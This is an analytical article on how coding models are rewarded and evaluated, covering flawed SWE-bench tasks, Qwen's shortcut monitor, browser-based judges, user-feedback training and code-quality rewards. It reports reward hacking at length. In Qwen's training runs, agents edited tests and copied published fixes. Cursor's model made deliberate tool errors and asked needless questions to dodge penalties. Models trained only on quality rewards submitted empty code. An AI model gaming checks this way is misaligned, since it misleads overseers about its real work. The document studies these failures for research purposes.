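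Suppose a trainer used the `get_annotation` task, and all eight rollouts in a group solved the problem but only one picked the right name. Training would then discourage seven correct solutions. The Qwen Team try to filter such tasks out.

A model can also pass these tests by remembering the original fix instead of working out the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

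OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. The reviewers found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and overly lenient tests.

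The best models now pass some of the broken tasks. Over eight months, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted 482 tasks that weren't broken and about 69 whose main fault was lenient tests. A model that passed all of these would still need about 36 more to reach 587, and those would have to come from tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. By the investigator agents' figures, it would need 26 more. Models may have used the surrounding code to infer what the tests required, guessed well or remembered the fix, or the reviewers may have been too harsh. Inferring requirements from code would be a useful skill in real projects, but a benchmark score can't show whether the models did that.

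OpenAI conducted both audits, and it competes on these benchmarks. Epoch AI provides limited outside support by also labeling SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". But in METR's review, maintainers accepted hardly any of the patches that had failed the tests, which suggests that most failures by models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were genuine. Both findings can be true because models stop failing the sound tasks as they improve, so flawed tasks make up more of the remaining failures. When OpenAI published its first audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, which left about 95 failed tasks in a benchmark with at least 82 faulty ones. A plateau at that level could therefore be caused by the benchmark rather than the models.

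Writing the descriptions from scratch doesn't fully solve the problem. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 task descriptions in DeepSWE, one of the benchmarks on which Kimi improved, as underspecified. In those tasks, most of the models that passed had skipped at least one unstated requirement, so the tests didn't catch the omission.

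## Qwen's rewards beyond unit tests

Unclear descriptions and unfair tests cause trouble in training as well as in benchmarks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, published by Alibaba's Qwen Team in February 2026, describes training a coding model on many tasks that a program could check. By June, the team was arguing in *The Verification Horizon* that checking an agent's work had become harder than producing it. That paper reports experiments with four kinds of reward: tests with extra safeguards, a judge that operates web pages, user reactions, and an agent that inspects whole projects.

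### Cheap, faithful and hard to game

A verifier is whatever produces the score. The Qwen Team want it to have three properties: scalability, meaning it takes little enough compute to use on every training attempt; faithfulness, meaning it reflects what the person wanted; and robustness, meaning its judgments stay sound while the model learns to score well on them. They argue that most existing verifiers have only two of the three.

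| Verifier | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Robust under training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | yes | only in part | fairly |
| Language model as judge | yes | yes | no |
| Human expert | no | yes | yes |

Experts are too slow to score every program a model writes in training. One training run in Li and colleagues' experiments on partial credit produced 786,432 programs, and an expert spending five minutes on each would need about 33 working years. A language model can score that many, but if it overrates long code, for example, the longest attempts get the highest scores and the model being trained learns to write longer code.

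These ratings are opinions rather than measurements. Calling tests "fairly" robust seems generous, given what happened when the team trained on them without a monitor.

### Removing tasks with bad instructions or tests

Before training, a judge agent opens each task's project, runs commands and reads the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check what the instructions require. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for two unrelated operators. Another task was to fix an import error, but its tests checked physics calculations, so a patch could pass without fixing anything.

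The Qwen Team compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators using the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and is 100 for perfect agreement. When the judge was also given the developers' fix, its score was 90.8 for judging clarity and 81.2 for judging whether the tests matched the instructions.

Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. As in OpenAI's audits, what looks like a limit of the model may therefore be a fault in the tasks. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results than training on unfiltered ones on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The team published only training curves for this comparison, without repeated runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

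### Passing by finding the answer

An agent can pass even a fair test without doing the work, because the test checks only the final code, not how the agent produced it. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. An automatic reviewer then looked for shortcuts in the model's training attempts. The table shows five of the seven kinds of shortcut it found.

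| Shortcut | Share of attempts (%) | Passed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the published fix | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Looked up outside information about the fix | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Fitted the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Changed the tests or expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Changed the test settings or environment | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| *All attempts* | 100 | 60.0 |

These figures imply that the agent retrieved the published fix in 5.2% of passing attempts and 3.0% of failing ones. By Bay and Yearick's formula, training reinforces behavior that is more common in passing attempts, so it would teach the model to retrieve fixes. It would discourage fitting code to visible tests, which occurred in 26% of passes and 36% of failures. But the figures pool different tasks, while training compares attempts at the same task. Agents may tamper with tests mainly when they are stuck on a hard task,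 in which case a low pass rate among those attempts is weak evidence that tampering doesn't help them pass.

To stop the shortcuts, the team added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network access and edits, and penalizes the parts that match a list of known shortcuts. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in recent attempts, and the recurring ones are added to the list.

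In the next table, a pass is "clean" if the monitor found no shortcut. The total pass rates are the sums of the clean and flagged passes the team reports.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor (%) | All passes, monitor (%) | Clean passes, no monitor (%) | Clean passes, monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 65.7 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
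| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 50.3 |
| Average | 68.8 | 61.1 | 40.2 | 60.5 |

On average, the share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so anyone choosing between the two models by test score would have picked the one that took shortcuts in more than a third of its attempts.

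Late in the unmonitored run, the clean pass rate dropped sharply, although the total pass rate stayed high. This resembles what the pessimistic hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show that the model lost any skill. Among attempts without a flagged shortcut, the unmonitored model passed 65% and the monitored model 61%. This comparison is biased toward the unmonitored model if it took shortcuts mostly on harder tasks. Even so, the monitor seems to have made the model cheat less rather than solve problems better.

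The same monitor penalized shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards. If the model had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, passes that used it would have been counted as legitimate. The team could have tested for this by having people audit some passing attempts, or by running both models without access to published fixes, but they report neither check.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a similar experience. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes creating tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working project. The model has to rebuild the feature, and the project's tests supply the reward. As the model improved, it found increasingly sophisticated workarounds, such as recovering details of the deleted code from leftover files. Cursor also relied on monitoring tools to find these workarounds.

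### Judging web pages in a browser

A web page can run without errors and still look bad, so the Qwen Team first tried a judge that scores screenshots and source code against a rubric. Each task's rubric had about 26 items. About 38% of them checked whether the page worked, most of the rest covered content, appearance, layout and ease of use, and only 7% were technical.

The team compared the judge with people on 671 tasks and eight models. The judge put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did. But on 15,698 pairs of individual pages, it agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. The team don't explain how they counted ties, which could account for some of the disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of pages can produce a good ranking of models even when individual verdicts are unreliable. A training reward has to compare attempts at one task, so agreement on individual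 pages matters more for training.

This judge also can't assess what happens after a click, and models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. In the team's alternative, a planning model reads the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records the results, and a judge model scores the recording and the code. Planning all the actions in advance takes less compute than having an agent choose each one after seeing the last result, and it prevents errors from building up. In the team's training curves, this reward led to higher scores than the static judges without making the code longer.

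They also had a model make four versions of each page, kept the version that the interactive judge liked best, and trained the model to imitate it. The model's score on an internal benchmark with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on QwenWebBench, an internal automatic benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545. QwenWebBench uses the Elo scale, on which a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. Repeating parts of the evaluation moved other models' ratings by as much as 30 points.

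The human scores are the better evidence, because QwenWebBench appears to use the same interactive judge that selected the training pages. But the team didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen pages, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice with web pages rather than from the judge's selection. Neither benchmark measures how easy the pages' code is to change.

### Learning from users' replies

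For everyday work, the Qwen Team used the replies that senior engineers at their company had sent to a coding assistant in 125,528 conversations. A language model labeled each reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous response. For example, "Revert it" is negative, and a new request with no comment on the last result is neutral.

After the opening requests, 76.6% of user replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. *SWE-chat* found that users pushed back in nearly half of turns. Qwen's negative share may be lower because the team told the labeling model to choose neutral when in doubt.

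Unlike tests, these replies can contain objections to design. If the online shop's agent pasted a second copy of the address code, a developer might reply that the shop already had a helper for that. One engineer in the data asked why the assistant hadn't used a method the engineer had written for the purpose. Another rejected a database design, and a third objected that a fix would need endless additions as the project grew. The team had no category for design, so it filed these complaints under overaction, misunderstanding and inefficiency. Of all the complaints, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the request and 21.1% were about misunderstanding it.

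The simplest way to use the data is to train the model to imitate all the responses. The team's preferred method, Span-KTO, imitates only the responses that drew neutral replies. For the others, it measures how far training has changed the probability of a response:

r = log(probability now / probability before training)

It compares *r* with a running average, *z*. The quantity that training tries to reduce, leaving out weights, is

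−σ(β(r − z)) for an approved response and −σ(−β(r − z)) for a rejected one.

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. Training makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Because σ flattens out at both ends, training has little further effect on a response whose probability has already changed a lot.

Giving rejected responses slightly less weight during imitation helped, but larger reductions did harm. A response that a user rejects can still contain a lot of competent work. The average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks was 41.8% with equal weights, 44.4% when rejected responses had a weight of 0.8, 35.1% with a weight of 0.5, and 37.2% when the team dropped them.

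Span-KTO did better than plain imitation on all five benchmarks. It raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8% and added 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The largest gain was on the company's private Aone-bench, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

Outsiders can't inspect Aone-bench, and the team don't say how many tasks it has or how they grade them. The conversations and the benchmark both come from inside the company, so the model may have learned local conventions, which would help the company's engineers but might not carry over to other projects. The model also improved on the public benchmarks, but by less. Even the 5.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified may be slightly too high, because the team chose β by comparing scores on the same benchmarks. With two other values of β, the model scored 57.6% and 56.4%, still above plain imitation.

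SWE-bench grades patches with tests, so the experiment mainly shows that feedback from users can improve test results. To assess behavior, a model scored attempts from 0 to 4 in six categories. On tasks the models failed, Span-KTO scored 34.5% higher than plain imitation on efficiency and 26.5% higher on communication. On solved tasks, the gains ranged from 0.5% to 6.8%.

A few items on the scoring sheet concern design or maintenance, such as whether the agent chose a simple, maintainable solution and whether it respected the project's structure and style. The team published only the category averages, so we can't tell whether those qualities improved.

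### Live feedback and its side effects

Cursor takes its reward from people using the product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting users' responses to the current model, updating it and releasing a new version in about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor doesn't report the underlying rates or error margins.

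Tracking whether an edit survives comes closer to measuring maintenance than running tests does. But users usually respond within an hour, while the shop's untidy patch would still be in place months later. Half of the conversations in the Qwen data also end within three rounds.

The model learned to exploit this reward as well. Cursor initially discarded attempts in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model began making such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Later it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less. Cursor's reward had encouraged questions that served only to avoid work, whereas the test reward in the "Salt & Pepper" example discouraged useful questions when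 nobody answered.

Cursor also trains on written hints. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long task, the trainer inserts a short hint there and records how it changes the model's next choices. Training then makes the model more likely to make those choices without the hint. In the shop's case, a hint could point out the existing helper just before the agent pastes a copy of its code. A reward for the whole attempt would instead apply to every step, including the good ones. Cursor reports using hints for coding style and communication, but has published no measurements of their effect on either.

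Cognition, the company that made FrontierCode, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that the new model scored 11% higher on SWE-bench Pro than its predecessor, which was built from the same pretrained model. The new version also overthought problems and checked its work excessively, which the benchmark didn't penalize. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio et al., 2026) reports that Cognition repeated the later stage of training from scratch to improve both the user's experience and the model's ability. For a separate agent called SWE-check, Cognition adjusted the reward using people's behavior during in-house trials, such as how soon they switched away from the agent.

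Reviewers' knowledge may help without any of this training. Roblox's *How We Doubled AI Code Acceptance* (2026) reports that the games company used years of its own code and expert reviews to raise the acceptance rate of AI suggestions from about 30% to over 60%, and that the improvement didn't depend on a new model. Some of the apparently poor judgment of AI models may therefore come from not knowing a project's conventions.

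### Evaluating whole projects

When an agent builds a complete project from a description, it can organize the code in many ways, and tests written in advance can't cover them all. The Qwen Team use a second agent to evaluate the result. This agent turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own checks, and gives an overall score.

Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, and some repaired the code before scoring it. The team rewrote the instructions several times and tested each version on up to four attempts at each of 104 projects. The share of projects for which the evaluator picked the best attempt rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added still more rules. With better instructions and Claude Opus 4.7 as the evaluator, the share was 70.4%.

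But the "best" attempt was the one that scored highest on the original project's tests. The team wanted an evaluator that could detect what tests miss, yet they chose its instructions by how well its judgments agreed with the tests. If it had ranked a well-structured project above a messy one with a slightly higher test score, that would have counted as a mistake.

They then used the evaluator to choose examples for another model to imitate. That model scored 11.41 before this training, and the table shows its scores at different points during it.

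| Training examples | 150 steps | 300 steps | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,139 at random | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 |
| 9,139 chosen by the evaluator | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 |
| All 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 24.75 |

Training on the evaluator's choices beat training on a random selection by 1.91 points at the end, although it was slightly behind at 150 steps. The model trained on everything scored highest, but its score dropped to 21.15 at 450 steps before rising to 24.75 at 600. Since one run's score can change that much between measurements, a difference of 1.91 points between single runs is weak evidence that the evaluator chose better data. At best, the evaluator made a small dataset more useful. The experiment didn't test it as a reward for reinforcement learning, where a model could have exploited the evaluator's mistakes.

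### Does every fixed reward wear out?

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. One reason is that a strong model eventually passes every task in a fixed set and can then learn nothing more from it. Harder tasks solve this problem without a new kind of reward, and Cursor selects and creates them during training.

The team's other reason is that models learn to game the score. They argue that any score will have gaps, because people often can't say everything they want until they see a result that lacks it, and that training pushes the model to exploit those gaps. Their unmonitored run shows this happening with tests. It doesn't show that the monitor had to keep changing, because they compared an updated monitor with no monitor. Testing that would have required a comparison with a monitor that stayed the same throughout training. Blocking all access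 to published fixes might also have removed much of the problem in one step.

Cursor's experience supports the claim more directly. Its reward contained both flaws before the model started exploiting them, so the reward seemed to work at first and stopped working as training went on. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk about Cursor's training, Lee Robinson argues that feedback, evaluations and task generation must improve together. These accounts give trainers good reason to expect that they will need to repair their rewards, but a few failures can't prove that every reward left unchanged will fail.

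Even a reward that models don't game can also fail to measure design. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-RM* that test feedback can't effectively distinguish between two successful attempts. The Qwen Team give the example of two bug fixes, one that removes the cause and one that only hides the symptom. They list how to score that difference as one of their unsolved problems.

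## Rewarding code quality directly

A trainer can also score the code itself, for example by counting the warnings from an analyzer, a program that looks for faults without running the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* reviews 628 studies on improving the quality of model-written code and re-runs many of the methods under the same conditions. Its only author, Prashank Kadam, works at Cerby, the company that funded it. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the screening and data extraction, and Kadam reviewed its decisions.

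Of the 628 studies, 335 targeted speed, 182 targeted security, and 130 targeted readability or maintainability. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted, so a method that makes code more readable could also make it slower or less secure without the study detecting it.

The review found only five studies that rewarded readability or maintainability with a learned score, meaning one from a model trained to predict quality. Two of the best-known attempts to train for quality evaluated their models with the same signal used in training. In CodeUltraFeedback, GPT-3.5 labeled the training data and then graded the trained model. REAL, which used reinforcement learning, tested its model with the same program analysis that had supplied the reward, and its maintainability check only looked for type errors, such as adding a number to a piece of text. When the same grader is used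 for training and testing, a higher score may mean that the code is better or only that it fits the grader's criteria.

### Why a model learned to write nothing

Kadam recounts that the model in the REAL study submitted empty code or comments when it was rewarded for quality alone. This makes sense, because an empty program has no type errors, duplicated lines or long functions. Another study in the review found that empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a widely used formula.

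Suppose an analyzer scores the quality of patches for the online shop from 0 to 1. The table compares a reward for quality alone with one that counts quality only if the tests pass.

| Rollout | Tests | Quality | Advantage, quality alone | Advantage, quality if tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy patch | pass | 0.8 | +0.23 | +1.51 |
| Untidy patch | pass | 0.4 | −1.61 | +0.30 |
| Tidy patch with a bug | fail | 0.8 | +0.23 | −0.90 |
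| Only a comment | fail | 1.0 | +1.15 | −0.90 |

If the reward measures only quality, training encourages the comment most and discourages the working but untidy patch most. The combined reward gives the comment nothing and strongly favors the tidy patch that works.

Averaging the scores would also put the four rollouts in a sensible order, with both working patches on top. But on a hard task where every attempt fails, the attempts would differ only in their quality scores, and the comment would again rank first.

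The combined reward also lets the model learn when every patch passes, but GRPO can then magnify tiny differences in quality. If seven passing patches score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the higher-scoring patch gets an advantage of +2.65. On tasks the model has mastered, a quirk of the analyzer could therefore influence training as strongly as a single working fix does on a hard task.

### Comparing methods with the best of four samples

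Many methods for improving code call the model several times, for instance to write a program, criticize it and revise it. But a model can give different answers to the same request, so asking several times and keeping the best answer also improves the result. Suppose four samples contain 9, 7, 5 and 3 faults, an average of 6. A method that uses four calls to produce a program with 4 faults beats the average sample but does worse than choosing the best of the four, which has 3.

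Kadam therefore compared methods with a baseline that draws four samples, filters them with the example tests in the task, and picks the one with the fewest analyzer warnings, weighted by type. He tested it on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. With Opus, a single answer had 21.4 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines of code. Adding a second instance of the model as a reviewer lowered this to 17.8, while picking the best of four samples lowered it to 15.3. A judge model's rating out of 5 rose from 4.30 to 4.47 with the reviewer and to 4.73 with the best of four.

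The issue count favors the best-of-four baseline because it includes warnings from the same analyzers used to pick the winning sample. Kadam therefore relies more on measures not used in the selection, including cognitive complexity, judge ratings and security tests. On these measures, the best of four matched or beat each of the other methods (quality instructions, planning, self-revision, a reviewer and retrieved examples) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

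He also tested 66 published methods on one of the Gemma models, scoring each on the main measure of the quality it targeted. Only one clearly beat the sampling baseline, and 22 did clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two wins.

With only one call, an instruction to write good code increased maintainability issues for all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, the "anti-slop" prompt made code much less eroded, but it listed specific habits to avoid and was compared with a baseline that didn't ask for quality. Kadam's baseline prompts already stated each task's quality requirement, so a general instruction had less to add.

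### What training on analyzer warnings taught

Kadam trained the two Gemma models in three ways. In the first, they imitated working solutions with no warnings. In the second, they learned to prefer whichever of two working solutions had fewer warnings. In the third, they were trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) and rewarded for passing the tests without any warnings. The table lists results for the 31-billion-parameter model first and the 26-billion-parameter one second. All the trained models also used the best of four samples.

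| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 / 28.9 | 9.8 / 9.7 | 3.74 / 3.96 |
| Best of four | 19.2 / 20.7 | 8.9 / 9.9 | 4.48 / 4.27 |
| Revision to remove warnings | 10.2 / 10.8 | 9.0 / 9.4 | 3.94 / 3.84 |
| Imitation | 16.7 / 18.1 | 8.5 / 9.6 | 4.54 / 4.37 |
| Preference training | 15.1 / 16.7 | 8.7 / 9.7 | 4.51 / 4.19 |
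| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 / 14.0 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 4.51 / 4.44 |

Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the issues that remained after choosing the best of four. It had much less effect on the other measures. Complexity didn't change detectably for either model, and the judge's rating clearly rose only for the smaller model. People rated the code 0.07 points higher than the baseline's, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

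The models clearly learned what the reward measured, but there is little evidence that they learned anything more. A wider benefit could still exist, because the human ratings cover only a few programs per method, and choosing the best of four answers already discards the untidiest ones, which leaves less for training to improve.

Revising code to remove warnings shows the problem more clearly. The revised code had about half as many issues as the best of four, yet the judge rated it lower on all four models. Issue counts did track human opinion across 440 programs that Kadam rated himself, with a correlation of −0.81 between the count and his ratings. But programs with few warnings may also be better in many other ways, and removing warnings doesn't necessarily bring those improvements. In another study from the review, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed an analyzer's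 checks.

The effect on correctness is uncertain. After reinforcement learning, the larger Gemma model's score on HumanEval+, an older set of short exercises, fell from 96.1% to 88.3%. The smaller model's rose from 89.2% to 92.9%, which could be chance. The larger model may have memorized some of these exercises, or its initial score may have been so high that it was more likely to fall than rise. On contest problems published after both models' training data ended, neither model's score clearly changed, although a loss of less than about six points could have gone unnoticed.

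The quality measurements came from short tasks, mostly single functions, so they couldn't show whether a model had learned to look for an existing helper elsewhere in a project, as the shop's tidy patch requires.

### Judges that apply a rubric

A judge model could assess that kind of decision if its rubric included a criterion such as "uses the shared helper and removes the duplicate copies". But the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened with Qwen's static web-page judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures this in models trained to answer medical and science questions.

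In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with a separate rubric for each question. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, applied the rubrics in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B applied them in others. Three frontier models then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training. With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the frontier models' score rose a little and then leveled off.

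At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three frontier models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the frontier models on a seemingly tolerable 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The stronger judge agreed on 92% in both. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

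The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it only discussed the right topic. A code judge could easily make the first mistake with the shop's rubric by giving full credit to a patch that calls the helper but leaves the duplicate copies in place.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred its answers only when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria had rewarded answers for including particular content. A coding rubric that rewards documentation, error handling and extra options could similarly encourage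 verbose patches like those METR's maintainers rejected.

None of these experiments involved code, which has some safeguards that medical answers lack. Programs that fail their tests can be denied the reward, and an analyzer can check some criteria, such as duplication. But among patches that pass the tests, the judge's scores would still determine which ones earn more for good design, so its mistakes would matter there just as they do in medicine. How large the problem would be is unknown, because the evidence on code judges is mixed. Kadam's main judge ranked programs much as he did, with a correlation of 0.79. In another study in his review, judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Renaming variables or adding comments changed other judges' scores.

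Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities should shrink as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score, even though the training reward kept rising.

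### Does quality improve without a reward for it?

Rewarding code quality directly would matter less if models' code became more maintainable anyway as they got better at passing tests. *PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models on 2,695 Python tasks and found no reliable improvement of this kind. In the table, the Code Smell Score runs from 0 to 10 and the Maintainability Index from 0 to 100, and higher is better on both. The first figure in each pair covers all programs, and the second covers only those that worked.

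| Model | Tests passed (%) | Code Smell Score | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 52.5 | 4.45 / 4.21 | 71.1 / 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 3.78 / 3.27 | 70.8 / 76.1 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 64.2 | 3.88 / 3.87 | 67.4 / 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B-FP8 | 82.0 | 3.83 / 3.87 | 65.3 / 66.2 |

Larger models passed more tests, but the Code Smell Score showed no steady trend and the Maintainability Index fell with each increase in model size. Working solutions to the same task also varied a lot in quality. When at least two models solved a task, the best and worst solutions differed by an average of 2.8 points on the Code Smell Score and 8.5 on the Maintainability Index. Wakamatsu and colleagues mainly aimed to predict these scores from a model's internal activity before it writes any code, which could help developers choose a model for each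 task.

The falling index is weak evidence of worse code, because the index depends heavily on length. Its formula is

index = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) / 171,

where *V* is the Halstead volume, *C* the cyclomatic complexity and *L* the number of lines. Doubling both the volume and the number of lines costs 8.7 points, while ten extra branches cost only 1.3. Code that is about 60% longer would account for the whole drop from 71.1 to 65.3. The larger drop among working programs is even harder to interpret, since the strongest model solved harder tasks, which probably need longer programs.

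The Code Smell Score penalizes short programs heavily for minor problems because it subtracts points based on the number of warnings per statement. Two minor warnings in a five-statement program lower the score by 4 points out of 10. The average score also obscures differences between types of problems. Among working programs, Qwen3.5 had the best score of the four models on the two sets of simple exercises and the worst on contest problems. The models differ in size, design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of getting better at passing tests.

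Kadam found a much more favorable pattern across 13 models, ranging from Gemma 4 to GPT-6.1 Sol. Models that solved more contest problems had fewer maintainability issues (a correlation of −0.96) and higher judge ratings (0.90). Models that did better on DeepSWE's repository tasks also had less erosion on SlopCodeBench (−0.97). This is good evidence that the strongest current models write cleaner code than much weaker ones. But correlations over such a wide range can hide differences between models of similar ability, like the gap in erosion between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The issue counts and judge ratings include programs that didn't work, which may make the weaker models' code look worse. The developers of the stronger models may also have rewarded clean code directly.
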